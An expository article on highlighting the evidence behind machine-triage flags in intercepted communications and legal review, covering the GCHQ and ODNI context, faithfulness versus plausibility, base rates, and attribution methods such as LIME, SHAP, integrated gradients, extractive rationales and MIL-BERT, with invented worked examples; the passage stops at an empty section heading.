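# Evidence Highlighting in Machine Triage of Documents and Intercepted Messages

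## How machine triage works and what a highlight is for

Machine triage is the use of software to sort a collection of documents or messages too large for people to read in full, so that they read only the items most likely to matter. Intelligence services do this with intercepted communications. Law firms do it with the emails and files that a client must disclose in litigation, and call it technology-assisted review. The sorting program is often a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have judged relevant or not relevant. The program flags an item when it sends that item to a human reviewer.

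A flag alone gives the reviewer little to work with. Many tools therefore add highlights, which mark the words, passages or metadata that supposedly led to the flag, for instance by colouring them in the text or quoting a sentence beside the flag. A highlight may or may not reflect what the model relied on, and this is separate from whether it speeds the reviewer up or misleads them.

### From collection to decision

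The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) gave a detailed official account of the workflow, based on evidence from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, about its bulk interception in 2014. Most of the figures on volume are withheld from the published report. GCHQ first chose which of the roughly 100,000 communications links that make up the core of the internet to access, by the likely value of their traffic. One system compared the passing traffic with a list of identifiers tied to known targets, kept the matches and discarded the rest. A second system, used on fewer links, applied broader selection rules and then ran automated searches that combined several criteria to reduce false matches.

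The results of those searches reached analysts as a table. Each row gave some information about one item, which the analyst used to decide whether to open it, much as one scans a page of web search results. Analysts ranked the list before choosing, according to the opening statement issued with the Intelligence and Security Committee's report (2015). They left most items unopened. GCHQ lacked the resources to examine even all the messages that its first system had matched to known targets.

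The Committee described rules and searches. A trained classifier can be used at the same stage, between collection and the analyst. The following example shows what it does with one message. The message and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an email crosses a monitored link and reads, "The shipment of valves leaves Thursday. Call me when the truck is through." The system keeps the email because it matches a selection rule. A classifier then adds up points for the features it finds in the text.

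| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every item | −3.0 |
| Device that appeared in earlier intelligence reports | +3.0 |
| Route through a particular relay | +1.5 |
| The word "valves" | +0.3 |
| The word "shipment" | +0.2 |
| Score | 2.0 |

The agency has set its threshold at 1.0, so the email gets a flag and joins the review queue. An analyst sees the row, opens and reads the email, and either uses it in a report or discards it. If the email had scored 0.9, no analyst would have seen it. A highlight can appear in the row, where it affects what the analyst opens, and in the opened item, where it affects what they read first.

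### What the record holds besides words

An intercept is a communication obtained by signals intelligence. It has content and metadata, such as the sender, time, route and device. The UK government's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice* sets out the legal distinction between content and "systems data", and notes that some communications consist entirely of systems data. A tool that can only highlight words cannot mark evidence in those communications.

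The Intelligence and Security Committee wrote that it was surprised to learn that the main value of bulk interception to GCHQ lay less in reading messages than in the information associated with them. This information included the basic who, when and where, as well as characteristics derived from the content.

A classifier doesn't inherently give words more weight than metadata either. It uses whatever separated relevant from irrelevant items in its training examples. If most of the relevant items came from one device or one route, that field will predict relevance better than any noun. A code word or a bad translation can also hide the subject of a message while leaving its time and route intact. In the invented email, metadata accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points added to the starting score.

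### A convincing highlight that is false to the model

The points in the table are attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. They are exact for a model that only adds. A neural network combines its inputs in ways that are harder to divide into separate contributions, so tools have to estimate them. The other common kind of highlight is the extractive rationale, a passage copied from the item and offered as the reason for the decision. In this example, it might be the sentence about the valves.

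Suppose the tool colours "shipment" and "valves". This misrepresents what drove the model's score, though an analyst who works on weapons procurement will find it entirely convincing. If both words were deleted, the score would still be 1.5, above the threshold. If the device were removed, the score would drop to −1.0 and the email would never reach the queue. The error does harm even if the email matters. The analyst may already know from the row that the device is a familiar one, and now counts the wording as a second reason for suspicion, when it moved the score by only half a point.

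Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone with power over others takes it for the model's actual reasoning. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending.

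Jacovi and Goldberg also show that highlights can improve users' decisions without showing what the model relied on. A tool could colour random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, because the look of a highlight would correlate with the model's accuracy. Yet every highlight would be false, since the model did not rely on the coloured text in particular. Asking reviewers whether a highlight seems right likewise measures only plausibility, because they cannot see what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a highlight as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which one can test by erasing those parts and running the model again.

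They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will deviate from the model somewhere. The practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

This distinction also appears in official guidance. *Four principles of explainable artificial intelligence*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has one principle that users can understand an explanation and another that the explanation correctly reflects the system's process. It is less clear whether a designer must trade one for the other. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared several explanation methods on language tasks and concluded that high scores on both may be possible. However, it measured plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, which are weak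 evidence of what convinces a working analyst.

### Rare targets and false flags

Three rates describe how well a classifier sorts. Recall is the share of truly relevant items that it finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly relevant. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant items that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the share of relevant items in the collection, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

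precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 messages are relevant, and that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 of the relevant messages and 999 of the 99,900 irrelevant ones. The queue therefore holds 1,079 messages, and its precision is 80/1,079, or 7.4%. More than nine in ten flags are false, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of irrelevant messages.

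At two minutes each, the queue takes about 36 hours to read. If highlights save 30 seconds an item, they save about 9 hours. Some 8.3 of those hours come from the false flags, simply because there are so many of them, so the saving consists almost entirely of quicker discards. That is where the risk lies too. Suppose that reviewers in a hurry also discard 8 of the 80 relevant messages because the coloured words look innocent. The share of relevant messages that survive review then falls from 80% to 72%. (A better classifier would help more than any highlight. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same queue would take about 6 hours.)

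The classifier missed 20 relevant messages, which never receive a highlight. They are among 98,921 unflagged messages, or about one in every 5,000. A team that read 5,000 of these at random, at the same two minutes each, would need about 167 hours and could expect to find one relevant message. Better highlights would not recover the missed messages, and a reviewer who sees only well-marked, sensible flags has no sign that any were missed.

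### What Directive 203 requires of the analyst

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for what analysts write at the end of this process. McMahon (2024), writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, traces these standards to the intelligence reform law that followed the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The current text is ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Its later recorded amendments concern annual training and the office that hears complaints about analysis. The directive does not govern triage tools and has no rule about highlights, but several of its requirements are relevant to what a highlight could be useful for.

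Highlights are most useful for sourcing. Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and describe anything that affects the quality of those sources, such as accuracy, age, access, and possible denial and deception. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, counts a single passage or quotation as a source, and its relevance should be apparent to a reader who looks it up. An extractive rationale is nearly a ready-made citation of this kind. It can serve as one even if the model relied on something else, because the citation supports the analyst's judgment, not the model's. But a highlight gives no information about credibility, such as whether the marked sentence is a lie or was planted.

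A highlight is much less help with uncertainty. ODNI requires analysts to explain the basis of their uncertainty and to express likelihood in fixed terms, on a scale of seven bands from 1–5% to 95–99%. A dark colour on a word means that the word contributed a large share of the score. Neither the colour nor the score measures whether the word is true or how likely the event it describes is. In the worked example, the average flagged message has a 7.4% chance of being relevant, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale.

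Products must also distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. A highlight marks a model's estimate on the sender's own words. This is harmless on a screen where everyone knows what the colour means, but it can mislead readers who don't once somebody pastes the coloured text into a report.

Analysts should support each judgment with relevant intelligence and a coherent argument, and acknowledge significant contrary information. Many highlights mark only text that raised the score. If the invented email had gone on to name a dairy as the buyer of the valves, the tool would probably not have highlighted that sentence. A tool can show negative attributions in a second colour, but these mark text that lowered the score. The dairy may have had no effect on the score at all, so the analyst still has to read the email.

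### Finding the passage, checking the flag, auditing the model

People who disagree about whether highlights work often have different jobs in mind for them. The simplest job is helping an analyst find the part that matters in a long report or an hour of recorded speech. NIST's *IARPA Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* describes a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran with this need in mind. The MATERIAL systems used English queries to search speech and text in less-studied languages, and had to display an English summary sufficient for the user to judge whether an item was relevant. For this job, a highlight fails if the important passage is somewhere else, and it hardly matters why the model ranked the item highly.

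Checking the flag is more demanding, because the analyst must find out whether the machine was right about this item. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires that staff be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace findings derived from AI, and that AI tools, where relevant, enable them to meet the sourcing and analytic standards. This does not mean a tool must have highlights, but a faithful one would help. In the email it would mark the device and the route, showing the analyst that the classifier had found almost no evidence in the text. The analyst could then judge the text for themselves. A flag can still be right when the reason for it is poor. The valves may be exactly what they look like, and an analyst who discards every item with a silly highlight will lose some good ones.

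The opposite danger is that a highlight looks equally convincing whether the flag is right or wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and lists persuasion among the purposes of human explanations. A vendor that wants analysts to accept its flags has an incentive to make its highlights plausible.

Someone else, typically an engineer or an inspector, audits the model by looking across many items to find out what the classifier has learned. ODNI requires AI in the intelligence agencies to be auditable for performance and compliance, with periodic audits. Highlights used in an audit must be faithful, and plausible ones can do harm because a reassuring highlight would conceal a shortcut in the model. If the device field dominates the attributions for a thousand flagged messages, the classifier has learned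 to recognise a handset, and it may well stop flagging the owner's messages when the owner buys a new one. The auditor also needs attributions for items that scored below the threshold, which never appear in the review queue.

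## Scoring each word of a flagged item

Some tools read an attribution for each word and field directly from the classifier. Others run the classifier again on altered copies of the item, sometimes thousands of them. The number of these model calls largely determines how much computation a highlight needs. The methods make different assumptions, so they can give the same word different scores.

We can compare them on an invented message from a sender on a watch list: "The centrifuge shipment leaves tomorrow. Invoice attached." A linear classifier starts with a score of −4.0 and adds a weight for each feature present. It converts the total score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and flags the message if the probability is above 0.5, which happens when *s* is above zero. Words not in the table have no weight.

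| Feature | Weight | Score without it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "centrifuge" | +3.2 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Sender on a watch list | +1.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| "shipment" | +1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| "tomorrow" | +0.4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "invoice" | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.94 |

The score is 1.9 and the probability is 0.87, so the system flags the message. Removing "centrifuge" clears the flag, but removing the sender field doesn't, even though the sender is the second-largest cause of the score. A display that marks only text doesn't show the sender's effect.

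### Keywords and linear weights

Keyword matching takes the least computation of any highlighting method. The tool colours any terms in the item that appear on a list, without calling a model. If a keyword rule selected the item, the coloured terms show exactly what triggered the rule. If a classifier selected it, they are accurate only if the classifier relied on the listed words. A list for weapons procurement might well contain "invoice", and the tool would then colour a word that lowered the score.

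A linear model gives better marks for the same price. Its score is

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *b* is the starting value, *w*ⱼ the weight of feature *j*, and *x*ⱼ its value in this item. The attribution of a feature is *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, which the classifier computed anyway. In the example *x*ⱼ is 1 or 0. Many real classifiers instead multiply the number of times a word occurs in the item by a measure of how rare it is in the collection, so a repeated rare word can outrank a common word with a larger weight.

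The method assumes only that the model is linear in the displayed features. But the attributions add up to the score, not the probability. If a tool colours each word by how far the probability falls without it, the drops for the four features with positive weights total 1.27, which is more than the probability of 0.87.

### Attention weights

Many neural networks for text use attention, a step that mixes information between tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token *j*, and turns the results into weights:

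αⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The token's new representation is the average of all the values under those weights.

Suppose a network of this kind processes the message, and the scaled products for four of its words are 2 for "centrifuge", 1 for "shipment", 1 for "invoice" and 0 for "tomorrow". If we ignore the other words, the attention weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. An attention weight has no sign, so "invoice" gets the same colour as "shipment" even if it pushes the score the other way.

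A tool that highlights attention usually uses the weights that feed the token used for the final decision. This requires no extra model calls, but every attention head in every layer has its own set of weights. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets, so the designer has to average them or pick some. This method relies on the assumption that a token's weight in a mixing step measures its influence on the output. That is questionable in the later layers, where the representation at the position of "shipment" already contains information from the words around it. Researchers dispute whether attention weights are faithful at all. Metadata gets a weight only if the designer has fed it to the network as tokens.

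### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. A word can't be changed slightly, so for text the tool uses the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the gradient-based methods. The simplest uses the gradient itself, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, and a common variant multiplies it by the input, *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. Both typically need only one or two backward passes, which compute gradients from the network's output back to its inputs.

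For the linear score, the gradient is the weight, so the method returns the first column of the table. For other functions, the method uses the slope at this one point to represent the word's whole contribution, which is often inaccurate. In the example, the probability curve flattens as the score rises, so further evidence in the message makes the highlight on "centrifuge" paler. If other suspicious words had raised the score to 8, the gradient of the probability for "centrifuge" would be about 0.001, compared with 0.36 at a score of 1.9.

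Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with this sort of flattening in mind. The tool starts from a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The attributions sum to the output for the item minus the output for the baseline. In the example, the probability rises from 0.02 for an empty baseline to 0.87 for the item. Integrated gradients divides this increase of 0.85 into 0.46 for "centrifuge", 0.23 for the sender, 0.22 for "shipment", 0.06 for "tomorrow" and −0.12 for "invoice".

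The tool approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the true value, so each item needs 20 to 300 forward and backward passes.

The baseline is the most important assumption here. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. Sarpong and Commey show how the choice of baseline changes the scores, using a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. Both answers are valid because each explains the difference from its own baseline. In triage, if the baseline were an ordinary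 message from the same sender, the sender field would score exactly zero because it is the same in both messages.

### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

The methods based on attention and gradients need access to the inside of the network, but an agency that buys a sealed product may get only its output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's output.

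For text, LIME makes many copies of the item, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a small linear model *g* to the results by minimising

Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for copy *z*. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) gives more influence to copies at a small distance *D* from the original, and σ sets how quickly that influence fades. The model *g* may use at most *K* words, and their coefficients are the attributions.

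The method calls the classifier once per copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by an image network took about ten minutes. For the invented queue of 1,079 flagged messages in the previous section, 5,000 copies each would mean 5.4 million calls. An auditor who wanted attributions for all 100,000 messages, flagged or not, would need 500 million calls.

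LIME assumes that the classifier is roughly linear in the presence of words for texts close to the item, and that deleting words is a good way to probe it. *TextExplainer*, an eli5 tool that applies LIME to text, checks the first assumption by testing its small model on further altered copies. It reports how often the small model and the classifier agree, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. In the tool's documentation, agreement was 99% for an ordinary topic classifier. The documentation also includes a test with an artificial classifier that responds to the word "medication" and to whether the document has an odd number of characters. LIME found the word but missed the length, and agreement fell to 79%. Adding document length as a feature raised it to 100%.

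A misleading highlight was harder to detect with a classifier that used strings of four and five characters. Deleting whole words produced a reasonable-looking highlight and 92% agreement, even though the classifier did not work with words. According to eli5, agreement can be high simply because the altered copies are too alike.

The check misses the watch-list sender in the same way. If LIME deletes only words, every copy keeps the same sender. A small model fitted to the example's score would include the sender's 1.6 points in its constant, making it −2.4 instead of −4.0, and would match the classifier perfectly. The designer has to know in advance that the sender field may matter and include copies without it.

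LIME can show when a classifier relies on metadata included in the text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that for one post the classifier had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

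Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same item can give somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users of LIME should not overlook such sources of uncertainty, but the coloured words do not show them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine adding the features to an empty item one at a time, noting how much the output changes as each arrives, and repeating this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change:

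φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!(*d* − |*S*| − 1)!/*d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, *d* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the main argument for this division. They show that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

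The exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations. That is 32 for the five features of the example, but over a million for 20, and Sarpong and Commey regard anything beyond 20 as generally infeasible. Tools therefore sample. Kernel SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee, fits a linear model to altered copies much as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weighting of the copies with

π(*z*) = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *n*) × *n* × (*d* − *n*)],

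where *n* is the number of features kept in the copy and C(*d*, *n*) the number of ways to choose them. LIME gives most weight to nearly complete copies. This formula gives just as much to nearly empty ones, and with all possible copies the fit returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample it returns an estimate, at one call per copy if a fixed value stands in for each missing feature, and more if the tool averages over several.

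As with integrated gradients, the result depends on the value used for a missing feature. If that value is zero, each feature in the linear example adds the same amount in any order, so its Shapley value is its weight. Lundberg and Lee instead average over the values that the missing feature takes in the data. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution becomes *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − average *x*ⱼ). The next table applies this formula to the message, with invented figures for how common each feature is.

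| Feature | Share of messages that have it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "centrifuge" | 1% | +3.17 |
| "shipment" | 10% | +1.35 |
| Sender on a watch list | 50% | +0.80 |
| "tomorrow" | 30% | +0.28 |
| "invoice" | 20% | −0.64 |

The average message scores −3.06, and adding these values gives 1.9. The sender now ranks below "shipment" because half of all messages in the collection come from someone on the watch list. These values suit an analyst who wants to know what is unusual about the message, but they would mislead an inspector who wants to know how much the watch list affects the flags, because the model still adds 1.6 points for a listed sender.

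Independence is a strong assumption for language. People on a procurement watch list, for example, presumably write "centrifuge" more often than others do. A tool that ignores such correlations will score combinations of features that hardly ever occur. If it allows for them, it can credit a feature the model doesn't use because that feature tends to accompany one the model does use. Choices like these are one reason attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

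### Removing words until the flag disappears

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost object that a long list of attributions does not show which words together produced the decision. They define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the classification, so removing only some of the set would not change it. These words can include metadata terms.

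Their search algorithm works like this:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation.
2. Of the words or combinations that fall short, take the one that lowered the score most and try adding each remaining word to it.
3. Skip any combination that contains an explanation already found.
4. Repeat step 2 up to a fixed number of rounds, 30 in their main study.

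In the example, the first round takes five calls and finds "centrifuge". The second round starts from the sender field and takes three more calls. It finds that removing the sender and "shipment" together clears the flag. Removing the sender and "tomorrow" also clears it, bringing the score to −0.1, so "tomorrow" completes an explanation even though it provides almost no evidence by itself.

For a document with *m* different words and an explanation of *s* words, the search needs about *s* × *m* calls if it never backtracks. A document with 200 different words and a 15-word explanation would take about 2,900. For linear models, a faster method is to delete words in order of their contribution until the class changes. Martens and Provost prove that this finds an explanation of the smallest possible size. The guarantee does not extend to other models, though a further search for smaller sets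 shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations and took up to two hours for each.

Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages from a company that helps advertisers avoid adult content. Half the pages had such content, and the vocabulary was 73,730 words. Their linear classifier was right on 96.2% of the test pages, and their non-linear one on 93.3%. With explanations limited to 30 words, the search could explain 84% of the linear model's adult classifications and 82% of the non-linear model's. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words for the linear model and 11.1 for the non-linear one. These averages leave out pages that would have needed more than 30 words, so the true figures are higher. The search took about three seconds a page for the linear model and nearly three minutes for the non-linear one, which was much slower to run.

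The words in the explanations varied widely from page to page, with 810 different words used to explain just 100 pages. A fixed list of the linear model's highest-weighted words needed more than 2,000 entries to explain even half the pages, so an agency could not simply give its analysts a glossary of trigger words.

The linear model's mistakes were easier to explain than its correct decisions. The search explained 90.3% of the pages wrongly classed as adult, using an average of 9.2 words, but only 76.0% of those rightly classed as adult, using an average of 15.3. One wrongly classified page had 66 different words and was no longer classed as adult when "searches" and "airline" were removed. The same may not hold for intercepts, where most flags are false, because half of these pages were true targets and the study used no metadata. If it does hold, many explanations of flagged intercepts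 will be short and some will look obviously silly.

A second test used about 20,000 newsgroup posts in seven broad categories. With explanations limited to 10 words, Martens and Provost could explain between 82% and 98% of the classifications, depending on the category and the model. The smallest explanations averaged 1.8 to 3.3 words. A model had assigned a medical post about organ donation to the category that contains the atheism newsgroup because of the single word "atheist".

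These numbers measure how little text one must remove to reverse a decision, not how much text the classifier used. The linear model's web pages had about 12 equally short explanations each, so a tool that shows only one leaves out the rest. Items with overwhelming evidence may get no explanation, because no short deletion reverses the decision. Martens and Provost did not rigorously test whether the explanations gave people any insight.

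### From scores to colours on a screen

A highlighting tool for neural networks has to reassemble words before it can colour them. These networks use a fixed vocabulary of tokens and split rarer words into pieces, so "centrifuge" might become "cent", "rif" and "uge". Gradient methods need an earlier step, because they give a score to each of the hundreds of dimensions in a token's embedding. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) adds these up to get one score per token. The tool then uses each token's position in the original text to group the pieces of a word, and combines their scores.

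The method used to combine the scores of a word's pieces can change the ranking. If the three pieces of "centrifuge" score 0.9, −0.2 and 2.5 (again invented figures), their sum is 3.2, their maximum 2.5 and their mean 1.07. If "shipment" is a single token with a score of 1.5, it ranks below "centrifuge" by sum or maximum and above it by mean. When attributions add up to the model's output, summing them by word preserves that total. But summing favours words with many pieces when the scores are all positive, as attention weights are. If LIME deletes whole words, it has no piece scores to combine.

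Finally, the tool needs a display threshold, the minimum weight a word must have to be coloured. This is separate from the threshold for flagging an item, and a designer can adjust it without changing the model. At a display threshold of 1.0, the tool colours "centrifuge" and "shipment". At 2.0 it colours only "centrifuge", and at 0.3 it colours "centrifuge", "shipment" and "tomorrow". "Invoice" has a negative weight, so the tool doesn't colour it at any of these settings.

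Other tools show a fixed number of words. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant limit, but suggested that it could be as high as the user can handle. For linear models, Martens and Provost prefer to show the fewest top words whose removal would change the class. In the example, this rule would colour only "centrifuge" and leave out the sender, even on a screen with room for metadata.

A design also needs a rule for the depth of colour. Many designs give the darkest shade to the highest-scoring word in each item, so a message that barely passed the threshold on several weak words looks as alarming as one with a score of 8. Scaling the colours across the whole collection would preserve the difference, but leave many flagged items with almost no colour.

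None of these settings helps when part of the score comes from something outside the text. In its document-length example, eli5 lists the length and its score on a separate line above the coloured passage. A triage screen could list "sender on a watch list, +1.6" in the same way.

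## Models that select or quote a passage

Most of the methods above estimate what a trained classifier relied on, and the estimate can be wrong. A designer can avoid part of this problem by requiring the model to select a passage as evidence before it classifies the item. Large language models can also quote a passage beside their answer, but the answer may not depend on the quotation.

### A selector and a predictor

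*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole item and gives each word a probability of being kept. A predictor then makes the decision using only the kept words, which form the extractive rationale.

Left to itself, the selector would keep everything, since more text usually helps the predictor. Lei and colleagues therefore train both networks to minimise

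cost = (prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (breaks),

where a break is any point at which a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The λ₁ term penalises length and the λ₂ term penalises scattered words. Take the centrifuge message from the previous section, with both λs at 0.05 and a correct answer of 1. The predictions are invented.

| Kept words | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Break penalty | Cost |
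|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "centrifuge" | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| "centrifuge shipment" | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| "centrifuge", "tomorrow" | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| All seven words | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.36 |

The phrase "centrifuge shipment" costs least. With smaller penalties the whole message would win.

Nobody has to mark passages for training. The networks learn from the same labelled items as an ordinary classifier, and the selector finds out which words matter from the predictor's errors. The difficulty is that a text of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' main test, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. The training program therefore draws a few selections at random from the selector's current probabilities, computes the cost of each, and adjusts the selector by the average of

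cost × ∂ log *p*(selection | item)/∂θ,

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. This makes expensive selections less likely relative to cheap ones. Later designs, such as the one in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a yes-or-no choice that lets ordinary gradients through. That design also aims for a fixed share of kept words, which would be awkward in triage because a false flag with no real evidence in it would still get its quota of colour.

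The main test used beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. About 1,000 reviews had labels showing which sentences discussed which aspect. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. With about the same share of words selected, the figure was 80.6% for words chosen by attention weight and 38.3% for the top-weighted words of a linear model. For palate, all three did worse, at 80.2%, 65.3% and 24.9%.

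These percentages measure agreement with human labels, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. They also come from favourable data. Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, which can confuse the model, so Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged. An agency whose watch-listed senders write mostly about one subject would have the same problem and might have no such subset to train on.

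A second experiment tested whether the selected words were enough to find similar questions on a technical help forum. Using only those words, 11.6% of the text, the system scored 54.6 on a 100-point ranking measure. It scored 53.0 with the full body of each question and 60.0 with the human-written title alone.

The design guarantees that the predictor used only the words the selector kept. It doesn't explain why the selector kept them, and a jointly trained selector can encode its own prediction in its selection. The guarantee doesn't cover metadata such as the sender field if a designer feeds it straight to the predictor, so that field has to go through the selector too.

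*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) includes a comparison method that trains a predictor on full texts, freezes it, and then trains one selector to find text that favours the positive class and another to find text that favours the negative. This method cannot guarantee that the decision used only the selected text, because the predictor read the whole text. However, it shows an analyst the best evidence against the flag, which Lei and colleagues' design does not.

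### Flagging an item for its strongest passage

For a long report or a month of someone's messages, it is more practical to score passages than words. Multiple-instance learning treats the item as a bag of passages and counts the bag as relevant if at least one passage is. The designer labels only whole items, and the model has to work out which passages earned the label. In the simplest version, the item's score is the score of its strongest passage:

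*s*(item) = max [*s*(passage 1), *s*(passage 2), …].

The tool flags the item if this exceeds the threshold, and highlights the winning passage.

This rule wrongly flags long items more often, because every extra passage is another chance for a mistake. If a model wrongly scores one irrelevant passage in 1,000 above the threshold, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of irrelevant items with 20 passages and 63% of those with 1,000. The rule also misses evidence spread across passages, such as a part number in one message and a delivery date in another, when neither is suspicious alone.

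*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind from the research institute SRI International, funded by IARPA and others. In most experiments, the system cuts the text into overlapping windows of 256 tokens that start 64 tokens apart, and a pretrained language model converts each window into a list of numbers. Training such a model normally requires storing intermediate results for every window, although only the strongest window for each class affects the update. MIL-BERT first finds those windows in a pass that stores no intermediate results, then runs only them again to compute the gradients. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected windows, not the length of the item. Computing time still grows with length and can approach 100 seconds for one training step on a million tokens. The longest item in the tests had 882,343 tokens.

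In the main version, the selected window's score is the class score, so the highlight shows exactly the text that produced the score. The text may still be flagged without that window, however. If the threshold is 1.0 and the two best windows score 2.1 and 1.9, deleting the highlighted text would leave the flag in place. A variant that sends several windows through a kind of decision tree loses the direct link between window and class.

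MIL-BERT classified whole collections well. Trained on 817 news outlets labelled left, centre or right, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.87 on new outlets (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes). On individual articles it reached only 0.39, while random guessing among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. Cadigan and colleagues describe this as accurate classification of the smaller units, which the score doesn't seem to support. The model did better in a second test, on trigger warnings for stories, where it judged individual passages correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, a general language model. Even when the flag on a long item is reliable, the passage shown may be less reliable.

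The system also depends on the evidence being concentrated. It beat earlier systems at predicting celebrities' gender and occupation from their tweets, where a single phrase such as "my husband" can give the answer away. It did worse than earlier systems on age and fame, which Cadigan and colleagues suppose no short excerpt reveals. It came first on one of four standard document classification tests.

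A window of 256 tokens is about as long as a long paragraph, so it may be useful for a tool to colour words within it. Cadigan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a selected window from a left-leaning outlet and found that the phrase "fossil fuel industry" contributed the most. These word scores are also estimates, and they explain why the model selected the window, not the overall classification.

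### A mask for a finished classifier

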